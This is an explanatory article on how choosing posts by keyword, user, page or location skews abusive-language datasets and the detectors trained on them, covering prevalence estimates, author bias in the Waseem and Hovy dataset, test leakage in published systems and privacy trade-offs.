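# Sampling by user, page or location in abusive-language datasets, and how each choice skews the detector

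## Why is abuse not simply sampled at random?

Abusive language covers hate speech, harassment, insults and threats in text. People post far more than anyone could read, so social media companies, news sites and researchers look for abuse with detectors, which are models that label a post as abusive or not, or score how abusive it is. Moderators use detectors to decide which posts to review or remove, and social scientists use them to measure how much abuse circulates and where. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) point out in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* that nearly all of these systems depend on a dataset of posts that people have already labelled. How researchers choose those posts affects what the detector can later recognise.

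### How a detector is made and scored

Developers collect posts, usually through a platform's programming interface, and ask annotators to label each one according to written guidelines. Often three annotators read the same post and the majority label stands. Developers then train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its output matches most of the labels. They usually start with a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of general text, such as Google's BERT. Finally, they test the detector on labelled posts that they held back from training. Those posts normally come from the same collection and share its peculiarities, so developers cannot detect these peculiarities from the test score. A large language model can skip the training step and work from a written instruction, but its developers still need labelled posts to find out how well it does.

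Suppose annotators marked 10 of the 100 posts in a test set as abusive, and the detector flags 12 posts, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Its recall, the share of abusive posts that it flagged, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two numbers, so a detector with poor precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is high.

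The same calculation works for the 90 harmless posts. The detector left 88 posts unflagged and 84 of these were harmless, so for the harmless class precision is 84 out of 88, recall is 84 out of 90 and F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.74. It gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Accuracy does not, so this detector, which gets 90 of the 100 posts right, scores the same as one that never flags anything.

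### How rare abuse is

Prevalence, the share of posts in a population that are abusive, is low, though how low depends a good deal on what one counts. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of traffic, depending on the label. When they had crowdworkers label a random sample of English tweets from the spring of 2017, about 4% came out as abusive or hateful. Their "abusive" class was broad, including profanity that only shows intense emotion and has no victim. They had also already filtered out spam and retweets, so the 4% is a share of the remaining tweets.

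The figure for hate speech alone is much smaller. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) audited Twitter (now X) using random samples from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful under the platform's own policy. That is an unweighted average over eight languages, including French (0.60%), English (0.19%) and Portuguese (0.11%). Weighting the languages by volume lowers the average to 0.23%.

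A slightly wider definition of hate speech raises its measured prevalence considerably. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled tweets from the same day but also counted attacks on people for their politics, and found an average prevalence of 0.7% across eight languages and four countries. The effect is clearest in German, where prevalence was 1.0% in *HateDay* but 0.25% in the 2026 audit, whose policy definition covers attributes such as race, religion and gender. Political hate made up 66% of the German hate speech in *HateDay*. Offensive posts, meaning insults and swearing that attack nobody's group identity, were more common than hate speech everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

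Hateful tweets are a small share of all tweets, but there are still many of them. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that roughly 225,000 are posted each day across the eight languages. They calculated that someone reading 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one about every two days.

### What a random sample would cost

Drawing posts at random gives a representative sample, one in which every post in a defined population has a known chance of selection, but it yields few hateful posts. At a prevalence of 0.29%, finding 1,000 hateful posts means labelling about 345,000 posts (1,000 ÷ 0.0029). With three annotators on each post, that is over a million labels.

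In the 2026 audit's simulations of moderation, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that one person reviews 100 tweets an hour. They paid their own annotators between 5 and 24 dollars an hour, depending on country, education and experience. At those rates a million labels would take more than 10,000 hours, over five years of full-time work, and cost between 52,000 and 248,000 dollars. Nearly all of that time and money would be spent on harmless posts. The audit's random samples contained 706 hateful tweets out of 240,000, and each tweet was labelled three times, so finding one hateful tweet took about a thousand labels. In Portuguese, only 32 of 30,000 tweets were hateful.

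A thousand examples is a modest target. People express hostility in many ways, and Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a dataset with little abuse will lack linguistic variety, so a model is more likely to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Narrower categories need even larger samples. Only 0.025% of tweets in the audit were violent hate speech, so collecting 1,000 of them would require about four million posts.

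With a broad definition of abuse, a modest project could afford to sample at random. At the 4% rate that crowdworkers found in 2017, 25,000 random posts would contain about 1,000 abusive ones. The case against random sampling is therefore much stronger for hate speech and other narrow categories than for rudeness in general.

Most researchers sample where they expect to find abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 training datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive, although they thought the true prevalence was probably under 1%. Two datasets from computer-game forums, collected without targeted sampling, were only 1% abusive.

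Boosted random sampling is a compromise in which researchers draw a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues combined 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 that had strongly negative automatic sentiment scores and contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. In equal-sized samples of each, almost half the labels on the boosted tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with about 4% on the random tweets. However, the added tweets all came from a search for particular words.

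### Four ways of choosing posts

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys how researchers built 135 datasets in 36 languages. Its counts for the four methods relevant here are below.

| Method | What the researcher picks | What the collection contains | Datasets (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword sampling | Words or hashtags | Posts by anybody that contain them | 73 |
| Page-based sampling | A page, channel, forum or subreddit, or an account that receives replies | Incoming posts: what people write there or in reply | 26 |
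| User-based sampling | Accounts | Outgoing posts: what those accounts write | 25 |
| Location-based sampling | A place | Posts tied to it by coordinates, a place tag, a profile entry or an inferred location | 5 |

User-based and page-based sampling are easy to confuse because both can start from the same account. Collecting the tweets that a politician writes is user-based sampling, and yields one author with one person's vocabulary and preoccupations. Collecting the replies that the politician receives is page-based sampling, and may yield hundreds of authors who are all addressing one person. Wang and colleagues accordingly count a Twitter account as a "key page" when researchers gather the tweets sent to it. In abuse research, user-based sampling usually begins with suspected perpetrators, while page-based sampling begins with likely victims or places known for hostility.

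Researchers mostly use location to filter a collection they have made some other way, often to obtain a particular language or national variety; two of the five geolocated datasets are in Mexican Spanish. Four of the five also appear in the survey's list of keyword datasets. A typical procedure would be to search for a list of insults and then discard every result from outside the chosen country, so both choices affect the finished dataset.

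In the survey, 47 of the 135 datasets used more than one method, which is why the counts overlap. Researchers can combine methods by requiring a post to meet every condition, which narrows the collection, or by accepting posts that meet any one of them, which widens it. Davidson and colleagues took the narrowing approach for a much-used dataset published in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from a lexicon of hate speech, gathered the past tweets of the users they found, and kept only tweets that contained a term from the lexicon. Wang and colleagues list the result only as a keyword dataset, even though one step collected tweets from users' accounts.

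Seven datasets in the survey avoid sampling by including everything available from their source. The data are generally comments that came with the host's own moderation decisions, but this approach needs a cooperative host. Another seven used an existing model's scores to pick out likely abuse.

Of the 135 datasets in the survey, 70 drew on Twitter, 15 on Facebook, 11 on YouTube and 10 on Reddit. Twitter led mainly because its programming interface was unusually open, though researchers' access to platform data has since shrunk. Much of the evidence about sampling therefore concerns short public posts on one site. The counts don't reflect the datasets' size or influence, and the survey may have missed some recent datasets because its search for work published since 2023 covered only the first three pages of results.

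### What keyword sampling leaves out

Keyword sampling is the most common method because it is cheap and yields a lot of abuse, but it misses abuse that contains none of the search terms. Implicit abuse works through stereotype, sarcasm or metaphor rather than slurs or profanity, so a list of slurs will not retrieve it. Nor will the list retrieve slurs that the writer has misspelled to get past a filter. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked the tweets in the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities. Of 24,783 tweets, 24,563 contained at least one listed word. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets contained none, which gives a detector very few examples to learn from. Sampling by author, page or place appeals to researchers because they do not have to guess the vocabulary in advance, and the sample includes whatever implicit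 abuse the authors or visitors write.

Some keyword searches are narrower than others. Yin and Zubiaga ran the same check on AbuseEval, whose makers had searched for indirect terms such as "you are" and "gun control", and found that 2,163 of its 2,927 abusive tweets contained no listed word. In the boosted random sample from 2018, 2,292 of 4,965 contained none. Some of the difference arises because the three datasets define abuse differently, but the choice of search terms clearly matters.

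Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each dataset in turn, and every time the model strongly tended to classify posts without a listed word as harmless, even when the training data included thousands of counterexamples. In the 2018 data, 92% of the posts without a listed word were harmless, which made that absence a good predictor. Their detectors also made the reverse error, flagging harmless posts that contained profanity or a slur. This error was least frequent with the 2017 dataset, in which nearly every tweet, harmless or hateful, contained a listed word, so the words were less useful for telling the classes apart.

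### What "skew" means

Skew is a difference between the posts researchers collect and the posts the detector will classify. If *s*(*x*) is the chance that a post *x* enters the dataset, then simple random sampling gives every post the same *s*. Keyword sampling sets *s* to zero for every post that lacks the chosen words, and user-based sampling sets it to zero for every post from an account not on the list. Researchers can correct the skew by giving under-collected posts more weight where *s* is known and greater than zero, but where *s* is zero they have no posts to weight.

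Part of the skew comes from the proportion of abuse in the data. The example detector from earlier reached 50% precision on a test set with 10% abuse. Suppose the same detector runs on traffic that is 0.29% hateful, still catching 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 6 in every 90 harmless ones. Among 100,000 posts, it catches 174 of the 290 hateful ones and wrongly flags about 6,650 others, so its precision drops below 3%. Conversely, Vidgen and Derczynski note that on a dataset that is 70% hate speech, a system that flags every post achieves 70% precision and 100% recall.

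The rest of the skew is in the kind of posts collected, including who wrote them, what they were about and whom they attacked. This is harder to detect because a test set from the same collection has the same skew, but testing on another team's dataset reveals some of it. When Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on the 2017 dataset, it reached a macro F1 of 0.75 on held-back tweets from that dataset and 0.48 on AbuseEval. Some of the drop comes from differences in how the two teams defined abuse, so it doesn't measure skew alone.

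Whether a dataset is skewed depends on where the detector will run. Comments from one gaming forum are a fair sample for a detector that will moderate that forum, at least until its members or their slang change, but a poor sample for one meant for all of Twitter.

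## What does a dataset built from chosen users' posts teach a detector?

User-based sampling raises the share of abuse in a dataset because abusive posts cluster by author. Someone who has posted hate speech is more likely than most people to post it again, so a hundred of their tweets will usually contain more of it than a hundred random ones. The method's main risk comes from the same clustering, because when a few accounts wrote most of the abusive examples, a detector can score well by learning those people's style and favourite subjects, and may then miss abuse from anyone else.

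### How researchers pick the accounts

Most lists of users begin with a keyword search. Researchers search for slurs or hashtags, then collect the timelines of accounts that keep appearing in the results. Wang and colleagues list 21 papers under user-based sampling, and 17 of them also appear under keyword sampling. Such a dataset therefore consists of posts by people who use the search terms, although many of the posts don't contain those terms.

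Some researchers rely on moderators' decisions to choose users. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) describes a dataset built this way for a competition on toxic Wikipedia comments, held on the data-science site Kaggle. The organisers took a random sample of comments and boosted it with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked after reports of personal attacks, rather than with comments containing offensive words. The boosted random sample has 312,737 comments, 9.6% of them abusive, and leans towards the kind of abuse that other editors notice and report.

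Other researchers start with public figures instead of finding users through a search. Yuan and Rizoiu labelled tweets by 15 American political figures from across the spectrum for a dataset published in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, the hateful and abusive tweets fell into six themes, including Islam, women and immigration, and some of the hate was covert or implicit. Politicians and commentators rarely need slurs to make a hostile point, so their tweets provide examples that a slur search would miss. But the dataset covers only 15 writing styles, all from people with a public reputation to manage.

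The most elaborate method uses the network of who retweets whom. In *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) looked for hateful accounts that a word list would miss. They crawled 100,386 accounts by following retweets from one to the next, with occasional random jumps, and kept up to 200 recent tweets from each. They gave a score of 1 to every account that had used any of 23 terms found mostly in hateful talk, such as "white genocide", and 0 to the rest. They then updated the scores in rounds, replacing each account's score with the average of its own previous score and those of every account it had retweeted.

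An account that never used any of the 23 terms might have retweeted three others, two of them marked. If those three retweeted nobody, their scores don't change, and the account's score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 after one round and (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625 after two. Ribeiro and colleagues stopped at two rounds because with enough rounds all the scores converge on one value. They split the accounts into four equal score bands, randomly sampled at most 1,500 from each, and paid crowdworkers to judge whole profiles. The crowdworkers judged 4,972 accounts and found 544 (11%) hateful.

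Twitter's suspensions give some support to those judgements. By mid-January 2018 the company had suspended 96 of the 544 hateful accounts (18%) and 40 of the 4,427 others (0.9%). The method still favours users connected to people who used its starting terms, which came from databases of hate vocabulary and symbols. A misogynist who never retweets those users gets a low score. But low-scoring accounts also had a known chance of selection, so researchers can reweight the sample to represent the whole crawl, which they can't do with a hand-picked list. The labels describe accounts, however, so training a detector on posts would require labelling the tweets as well.

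### What chosen accounts add

Collecting posts from chosen users avoids having to guess the vocabulary of abuse. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the hateful accounts used fewer words connected with hate, anger, violence and terrorism than the normal accounts did, but swore more and used more words connected with love. A search for hateful vocabulary would have missed much of what the hateful accounts posted.

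Timelines also help with implicit abuse, which often depends on who is speaking and to whom. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a tweet that contained no slur and said only that something "should have happened long ago". It was a reply to a tweet about the Holocaust, and its author's profile displayed white-supremacist imagery. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, discuss a remark that women can't drive, made after an accident. It could be a sexist jibe or a woman's joke about herself, and knowing the author helps to tell which.

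Finally, hardly anybody posts abuse all the time, so a user's timeline also includes harmless posts in the same style as the abusive ones, often on the same subjects. These are useful training examples because the detector can't use the author's style to tell which posts are abusive. The benefit disappears if researchers keep only the abusive posts.

Mishra and colleagues name two biases that can spoil a user-based dataset. *Comment distribution bias* occurs when a small number of users wrote most of the comments, so a model can fit to those individuals. *Label distribution bias* occurs when the dataset includes only a user's abusive comments, so a model can treat the user's identity as a sign of abuse. A dataset containing only five abusive posts from each of a thousand accounts would have label distribution bias but not comment distribution bias. Both can lead to author bias, in which information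 about who wrote a post raises the detector's score without making it better at recognising abuse.

### A careful case: GermEval 2018

Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018) describe in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task* how they collected the data for GermEval 2018, a public contest for systems that detect offensive German tweets. They first searched for offensive words such as *Idiot* and *Schmarotzer* (roughly, "freeloader"), but in most of the results the search word was the only offensive term. They switched to the timelines of about 100 users, starting with people who regularly posted offensive tweets, and found a more varied vocabulary along with many harmless tweets from the same people.

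In the timelines, most of the offensive tweets were about migrants or the German government, while the harmless ones were often about other things. The names of the politicians Heiko Maas and Angela Merkel, and the word *Flüchtlinge* (refugees), appeared almost exclusively in offensive tweets. A detector trained on these tweets would have learned to label mentions of Merkel as offensive. The organisers therefore collected more tweets containing these words from across the political spectrum. They included users who were often highly critical on those subjects without necessarily being offensive. Otherwise a detector could have succeeded by picking out negative tweets about them.

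They also left out retweets, because it is often unclear whether someone who retweets a view shares it. The final dataset had 8,541 tweets, 34% of them offensive under a broad definition that included plain profanity. The organisers used a user-disjoint split, putting all of a given user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a system could learn a frequent offender's unusual style in training and score higher by recognising it in the test.

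If the 100 or so accounts supplied most of GermEval's tweets, the test set reflects the habits of perhaps 40 people. The overview doesn't give the number of tweets per account, and outsiders can't count them because the organisers released only the text and the labels. A user-disjoint split also can't reveal a skew that all the chosen users share. People picked for being offensive about the same government will have the same preoccupations on both sides of the split, which is why the organisers had to deal with topics separately.

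### How three accounts came to dominate a standard dataset

The best-known failure of user-based sampling is the set of 16,907 English tweets, labelled racist, sexist or neither, that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. It became one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, describe how it was built. Waseem and Hovy began with 17 search terms, including slurs, political hashtags and the abbreviation of an Australian cooking show whose viewers often made sexist remarks about the contestants. They noted which words and people recurred in the results, and included tweets from a small number of prolific users.

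Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers instead of text, so everyone who wanted to use the dataset had to download the tweets from Twitter again, and each team found fewer of them. Arango, Pérez and Poblete downloaded theirs in late 2018 for *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), and Chaudhry and Lease had even fewer tweets for *You Are What You Tweet* (2020). The table shows what each team found.

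| Team | Tweets found | Racist tweets | Share from the top racist account | Sexist tweets | Share from the top sexist accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klubička and Fernández, May 2017 | 16,172 | 1,942 | 99% (1,927 tweets) | 3,126 | 73% from two (1,320 and 964 tweets) |
| Wiegand and colleagues, published 2019 | 16,165 | not given | 99% (1,915 tweets) | not given | over 70% from two (1,320 and 948 tweets) |
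| Arango and colleagues, late 2018 | 14,949 | 1,851 | 96% | 2,988 | 44% from one |
| Chaudhry and Lease, 2020 | 10,103 | 6 | not given | 2,777 | not given |

Most of the disagreement comes from deletion. The top sexist account's 1,320 tweets are 42% of the 3,126 that Klubička and Fernández found and 44% of the 2,988 that Arango and colleagues had. But deletion doesn't explain the difference in the number of accounts that posted racist tweets. Klubička and Fernández found five, and only 15 racist tweets came from accounts other than the top one. Arango and colleagues had fewer tweets but counted eight accounts, and the top account's 96% share in their data leaves about 74 tweets for the other seven. Deletion can't add accounts, so the teams probably also had different copies of the data or counted differently. On any of these counts, one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets.

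Klubička and Fernández count 523 authors in the sexist class, but the top two account for 42% and 31% of its posts, and the rest have tiny shares. The effective number of authors, which is 1 divided by the sum of the authors' squared shares, is a fairer measure. It would be 523 if all contributed equally, but here it is between three and four. For the racist class it is almost exactly one.

The labelling rules probably made the problem worse. One rule let annotators mark an ambiguous tweet as hateful if its author had an offensive screen name and the topic also fitted the criteria. Klubička and Fernández note that the main author of the racist tweets had an anti-Islam screen name. To the extent that annotators applied the rule, the account's name determined the label, and a detector that learned to recognise the account was learning the annotation policy correctly. About 30% of the hateful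 tweets also contained the retweet marker, so some of the words labelled as hateful were written by other people, and a few of the retweeters were objecting to them.

Klubička and Fernández conclude that the racist tweets represent what five users wrote, not racism in general. They add that most of these tweets attacked Islam, so the target was narrow too.

### A classifier that reads no words

Arango and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how well a detector can do by exploiting author bias. Their hypothetical program ignores the content of tweets and recognises only two accounts. It labels everything from the account with the most sexist tweets "sexist", everything from the account with the most racist tweets "racist", and everything else "neither". For simplicity, every tweet from the two accounts is assumed to have the label the program gives it. In their copy of the data, 20%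 of tweets were sexist and 12% racist, and the two accounts wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and 96% of the racist ones.

| True label | Share of tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 20% | 100% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Racist | 12% | 100% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Neither | 68% | 85% | 100% | 0.92 |

The program's "sexist" and "racist" labels are always correct, so its precision is perfect for both classes. It labels about 80% of all tweets "neither", including the 68% that truly are neither and, from other people, sexist tweets (11.2%) and racist tweets (0.5%). Its precision for "neither" is therefore 68 ÷ 79.7, or 85%. It correctly labels 8.8% of all tweets as sexist, 11.5% as racist and 68% as neither, for an accuracy of 88%. Macro F1 is 0.84, and F1 weighted by class size is 0.87.

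Arango and colleagues report 87% for both the "micro" and the macro average. That figure matches the class-weighted average, and the "micro" rows elsewhere in their results also behave like class-weighted averages, so the macro figure should probably be 84%. The argument still holds at 84%, because a program that has never read a tweet gets a score that many researchers would have published.

Detectors usually see only text, not account names. But text can identify an author well enough when one person posts about the same subject nearly 2,000 times, and Wiegand and colleagues point out that a model trained on words can pick up an author's style or topics without being given the author's name. Two 2018 studies did add author information to a text-based detector and reported gains, but they tested only on this dataset.

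### What happened when Arango and colleagues ran the tests again

Arango and colleagues examined the two systems with the best published results on the dataset. Badjatiya and colleagues had reported an F1 of 93% in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar had reported 94% in 2018. The original code reproduced both figures, but they were inflated by leakage, because information about the test tweets had reached the models during training.

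Badjatiya and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled tweets to learn a numerical representation of each word, then trained a second model to classify tweets using those representations. They trained the network on the entire dataset, including the tweets and labels later used for testing. When Arango and colleagues trained it on only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%.

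To compensate for the shortage of hateful tweets, Agrawal and Awekar included each one three times. This is a standard technique, but they made the copies before splitting the data, so copies of one tweet could land in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues calculate that with 15% of the data held out for testing, 38% of hateful tweets would have copies in both sets. Among the hateful tweets in the test set, about 98% would have a copy in the training set, because a tweet lacks one only if both of its other copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. A system that simply memorised its training tweets could recognise that 98%. When Arango and colleagues made the copies after the split, macro F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

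Even these corrected scores are below the 84% achieved by the program that recognises two accounts. The corrected scores still included author bias, because the same accounts appeared in the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues next split the data so that no account appeared in both sets, and merged racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class.

| Test | Measure | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
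|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | Macro F1, three classes | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Leakage fixed | Macro F1, three classes | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| User-disjoint split | Macro F1, two classes | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| Trained on the full dataset, tested on another | F1 for the hateful class | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| Trained after capping and adding tweets, tested on the same other dataset | F1 for the hateful class | 52.8% | 62.3% |

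On the user-disjoint split, the two systems found 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. The second did barely better than a detector that never flags anything, which would have had a macro F1 of about 32% on the same tweets.

These results are averages over three harsh divisions of the accounts into training and test sets. In one, the three most prolific hateful accounts supplied all 4,099 hateful training tweets, and the test set contained the 740 hateful tweets by everybody else. In another, the top sexist account was in the test set and must have written nearly all of its 1,335 hateful tweets, so that test mainly measured whether a detector could recognise one unfamiliar person's hateful tweets. The proportion of hateful tweets also varied between training and test sets, which would hurt F1 even without author bias. The fall to 44% and 35% is therefore strong evidence that the systems had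 relied on familiar accounts, but its exact size is a poor guide to how they would do on a larger set of unfamiliar accounts.

The experiment is even less informative about racism. In all three divisions the top racist account was in the training set, which left at most about 74 racist tweets for testing. A user-disjoint split keeps each account on one side, so moving this one to the test set would have left almost no racist tweets for training. Splitting by user therefore reveals author bias but can't fix a class that comes almost entirely from one author.

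### Does limiting each author's posts help?

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per class from any user. This left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. The three most prolific accounts, at 250 tweets each, still made up half the hateful class. To bring in more authors, the researchers added all 1,430 hateful tweets from the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues. The combined set had 7,006 tweets, less than half as many as the original dataset.

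Arango and colleagues then tested on tweets from HatEval, a 2019 shared task on hate speech against immigrants and women. Systems trained on the original dataset had an F1 of about 21% for the hateful class, while those trained on the repaired dataset reached 52.8% and 62.3%. They take this as support for spreading the data over more authors.

The repair changed several things at once, which weakens the evidence. The researchers didn't report a result for the cap alone. The added tweets brought new authors, new vocabulary and another team's definition of hate speech, and they raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%, the same as in HatEval. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

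The improvement also came mostly from flagging more tweets. Agrawal and Awekar's system went from finding 13% of the hateful tweets to 87%, but its precision fell from 60% to 48%, and it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless tweets. Because 42% of the HatEval tweets were hateful, a detector that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59% on the hateful class. One of the repaired systems did slightly better than that and the other did worse. Macro F1, which also counts the harmless class, rose much less, from about 47% to 52% for one system and 54% for the other.

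On a user-disjoint split of the repaired dataset, the systems reached a macro F1 of 76% to 78%, but another problem affects these scores. Arango and colleagues added only the hateful tweets from the 2017 dataset, so every tweet from that source was hateful and a detector could gain points by recognising the source. This is the same mistake as including only an author's abusive posts, but applied to a whole dataset, and separating the users does not prevent it.

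Capping the number of posts per author is still sensible. Wiegand and colleagues also recommend it, and it has little downside when there are plenty of authors. Comparing detectors trained with and without the cap also tests whether the extra posts from prolific accounts help. If both detectors do about equally well on unfamiliar authors, those posts were adding little. A fair comparison would keep the source, the definition of abuse and the share of abusive posts constant.

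### An author's history as evidence

Platforms have users' past posts and may reasonably want their detectors to use them. Chaudhry and Lease tested how much this helps by giving a detector the author's latest 20 tweets along with the tweet to be classified. They split the data into training and test sets in two ways, by tweet, which allowed the same author to appear in both sets, and by user, which did not.

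On what remains of the Waseem and Hovy dataset, adding a history of 20 tweets by each author raised F1 for sexist tweets from 70.7% to 81.9% when the data was split by tweet, but only from 37.8% to 40.8% when it was split by user. The 20 tweets are the same for every post by a given author, so if the author is also in the training data, the detector can recognize the history and match it to a label. With a new author it has to use the content of the history, and the gain was about three points.

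By contrast, separating authors lowered F1 only slightly on the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues. Without any user history, F1 for the hateful class was 33.6% on a split by tweet and 31.0% on a split by user. That dataset began with a keyword search, and its hateful tweets came from 566 accounts. The user-disjoint split lowers F1 much more when a few accounts dominate than when many contribute, as one would expect if the drop measures author bias. Adding user history made almost no difference on this dataset, perhaps because over a quarter of its tweets came from accounts with five or fewer past tweets available.

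Studies elsewhere have found benefits from knowing the author, though usually smaller ones. Mishra and colleagues review work on a Greek news portal in which sorting commenters by how many of their past comments were abusive raised a detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random abusive comment above a random harmless one) from 79.2% to 80.7%. On a French gaming site, a detector that used only the pattern of who talked to whom had an F1 of 89%, against 81% for one that used the text. Ribeiro and colleagues found that network information raised the F1 for detecting hateful users from 52% to 67%. Some of that gain may come from the sampling, because they picked accounts partly by closeness in the retweet network and then tested a model that used closeness.

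Using people's posting history affects fairness as well as accuracy. Chaudhry and Lease ask whether someone who has stopped posting hate speech could escape a profile built on old tweets, and suggest giving older posts less weight. Mishra and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer methods that use author information to judge a comment over methods that judge the user, since a platform might otherwise exclude people from conversations for their past behavior.

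### Testing for author leakage in newer work

User-disjoint testing has still not become routine. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), a study of a related task, reports that many studies still split data by post, and cites earlier research in which this inflated scores by 5 to 10 percentage points on tasks involving authorship. The inflation can be much larger in abuse detection, as the fall from 70.7% to 37.8% shows, because the labels in some datasets are so closely tied to who wrote the posts.

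*Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026; HSD stands for "hate speech detection") describes ways to test whether a detector has picked up authorship. One test trains a simple model to guess each post's author from the numbers the detector computes just before classifying the post. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, and more accurate than guesses based on the same language model before it was trained on hate speech, that training has strengthened the link between the detector's classifications and the author's identity. A separate check compares false positives across authors. A wide spread suggests that the detector is reacting to certain people's style.

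Even a perfect detector could give a positive result on the author-guessing test. If one person writes mostly hateful posts and another writes mostly harmless ones, the detector's internal representations will help tell them apart because they encode hatefulness. Comparing false positives avoids this problem because it uses only posts that annotators considered harmless. However, it can't show whether the detector is reacting to a particular author or to a way of writing that the author shares with thousands of others.

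### Should datasets reveal who wrote what?

All of these checks require knowing which posts share an author, and many datasets don't include that information. Arango and colleagues asked the makers of two datasets for it. Davidson and colleagues provided it privately. The HatEval organisers, who had released only text and labels, declined. They cited users' privacy under the European Union's data protection law, and argued more broadly that hate speech detection should focus on language and not on users.

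HatEval's case for withholding author information has some merit. A list linking hateful posts to accounts could expose people to retaliation, and some of them will have been mislabelled or will have changed their minds. A detector meant to judge language should not need the author's name. Arango and colleagues accept the need for privacy, but reply that without any information about authors, nobody can tell whether the detector is judging language. This applies to HatEval itself, which Wang and colleagues list among the datasets that used user-based sampling. A few accounts might dominate it, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

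Wang and colleagues describe two common ways to protect users when publishing a dataset, both of which limit research. Publishing only post identifiers respects later deletions and lets researchers look up the authors, but the dataset shrinks as posts disappear. By 2020 Chaudhry and Lease could retrieve only six of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so the earlier experiments on that class could not be repeated from the identifiers. Publishing the text without identifying details keeps the data complete but hides the authors.

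Dataset makers can reduce the conflict. They hold the identifiers, so they can make a user-disjoint split before releasing the text, as GermEval did. They could also replace each account with an arbitrary number, which would let others make their own splits and caps. But anyone who found one tweet through a search engine could then connect it to the same person's other tweets in the dataset. Arango and colleagues ask, at minimum, for a statement of whether a large portion of the messages comes from the same users, which is safer than releasing identifiers or numbers. A count of posts per author in each class names nobody, and it would have shown in 2016 that one person had written nearly all the racist tweets.

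## What does sampling from pages and forums collect?

Page-based sampling gathers what many people write in one place, so a single prolific account is less likely to supply most of the abuse than under user-based sampling. The skew comes mainly from the place instead, because its subject attracts certain people and arguments, and its moderators delete some of what people post.

Researchers find abuse in two kinds of place, which produce different data. A *receiving page*, such as a news outlet's Facebook page, the replies to a politician or the comments under a YouTube video, gets abuse from its visitors. In a *hostile community*, contempt for some group is part of the members' ordinary conversation. Examples are the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, parts of Gab (a social network with many far-right users) and some subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities).

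On a page that receives abuse, the commenters are often strangers who disagree, and the target is usually another commenter or whoever the page is about. The harmless comments come from other readers reacting to the same news. In a hostile community, members mostly agree with one another, use slang that outsiders may not know, and talk about people who are absent. Their harmless posts are everyday conversation, and many come from people who also post abuse on the forum.

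### Pages that receive abuse

The choice of pages largely determines which topics a dataset covers. For *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*, Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018) collected comments from more than 40 public Facebook pages that they expected to attract discussion in Hindi among Indians. The pages belonged to news outlets such as NDTV, web portals, political parties including the BJP and Congress, student organisations, and groups that supported or opposed one side in recent university controversies. Annotators labelled about 21,000 comments as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive. Most of the aggression was political, as one would expect with so many parties and student groups among the pages.

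Some of these pages fit both descriptions, because opponents can attack a party on its own page and its supporters can attack the opponents there.

Kumar and colleagues also collected about 18,000 tweets, using hashtags on contentious subjects such as cricket matches between India and Pakistan and a ban on beef. They found more overt aggression on Facebook and more covert aggression on Twitter, and attributed this to the platforms. But they sampled Facebook by page and Twitter by hashtag, so the sampling method may explain some of the difference.

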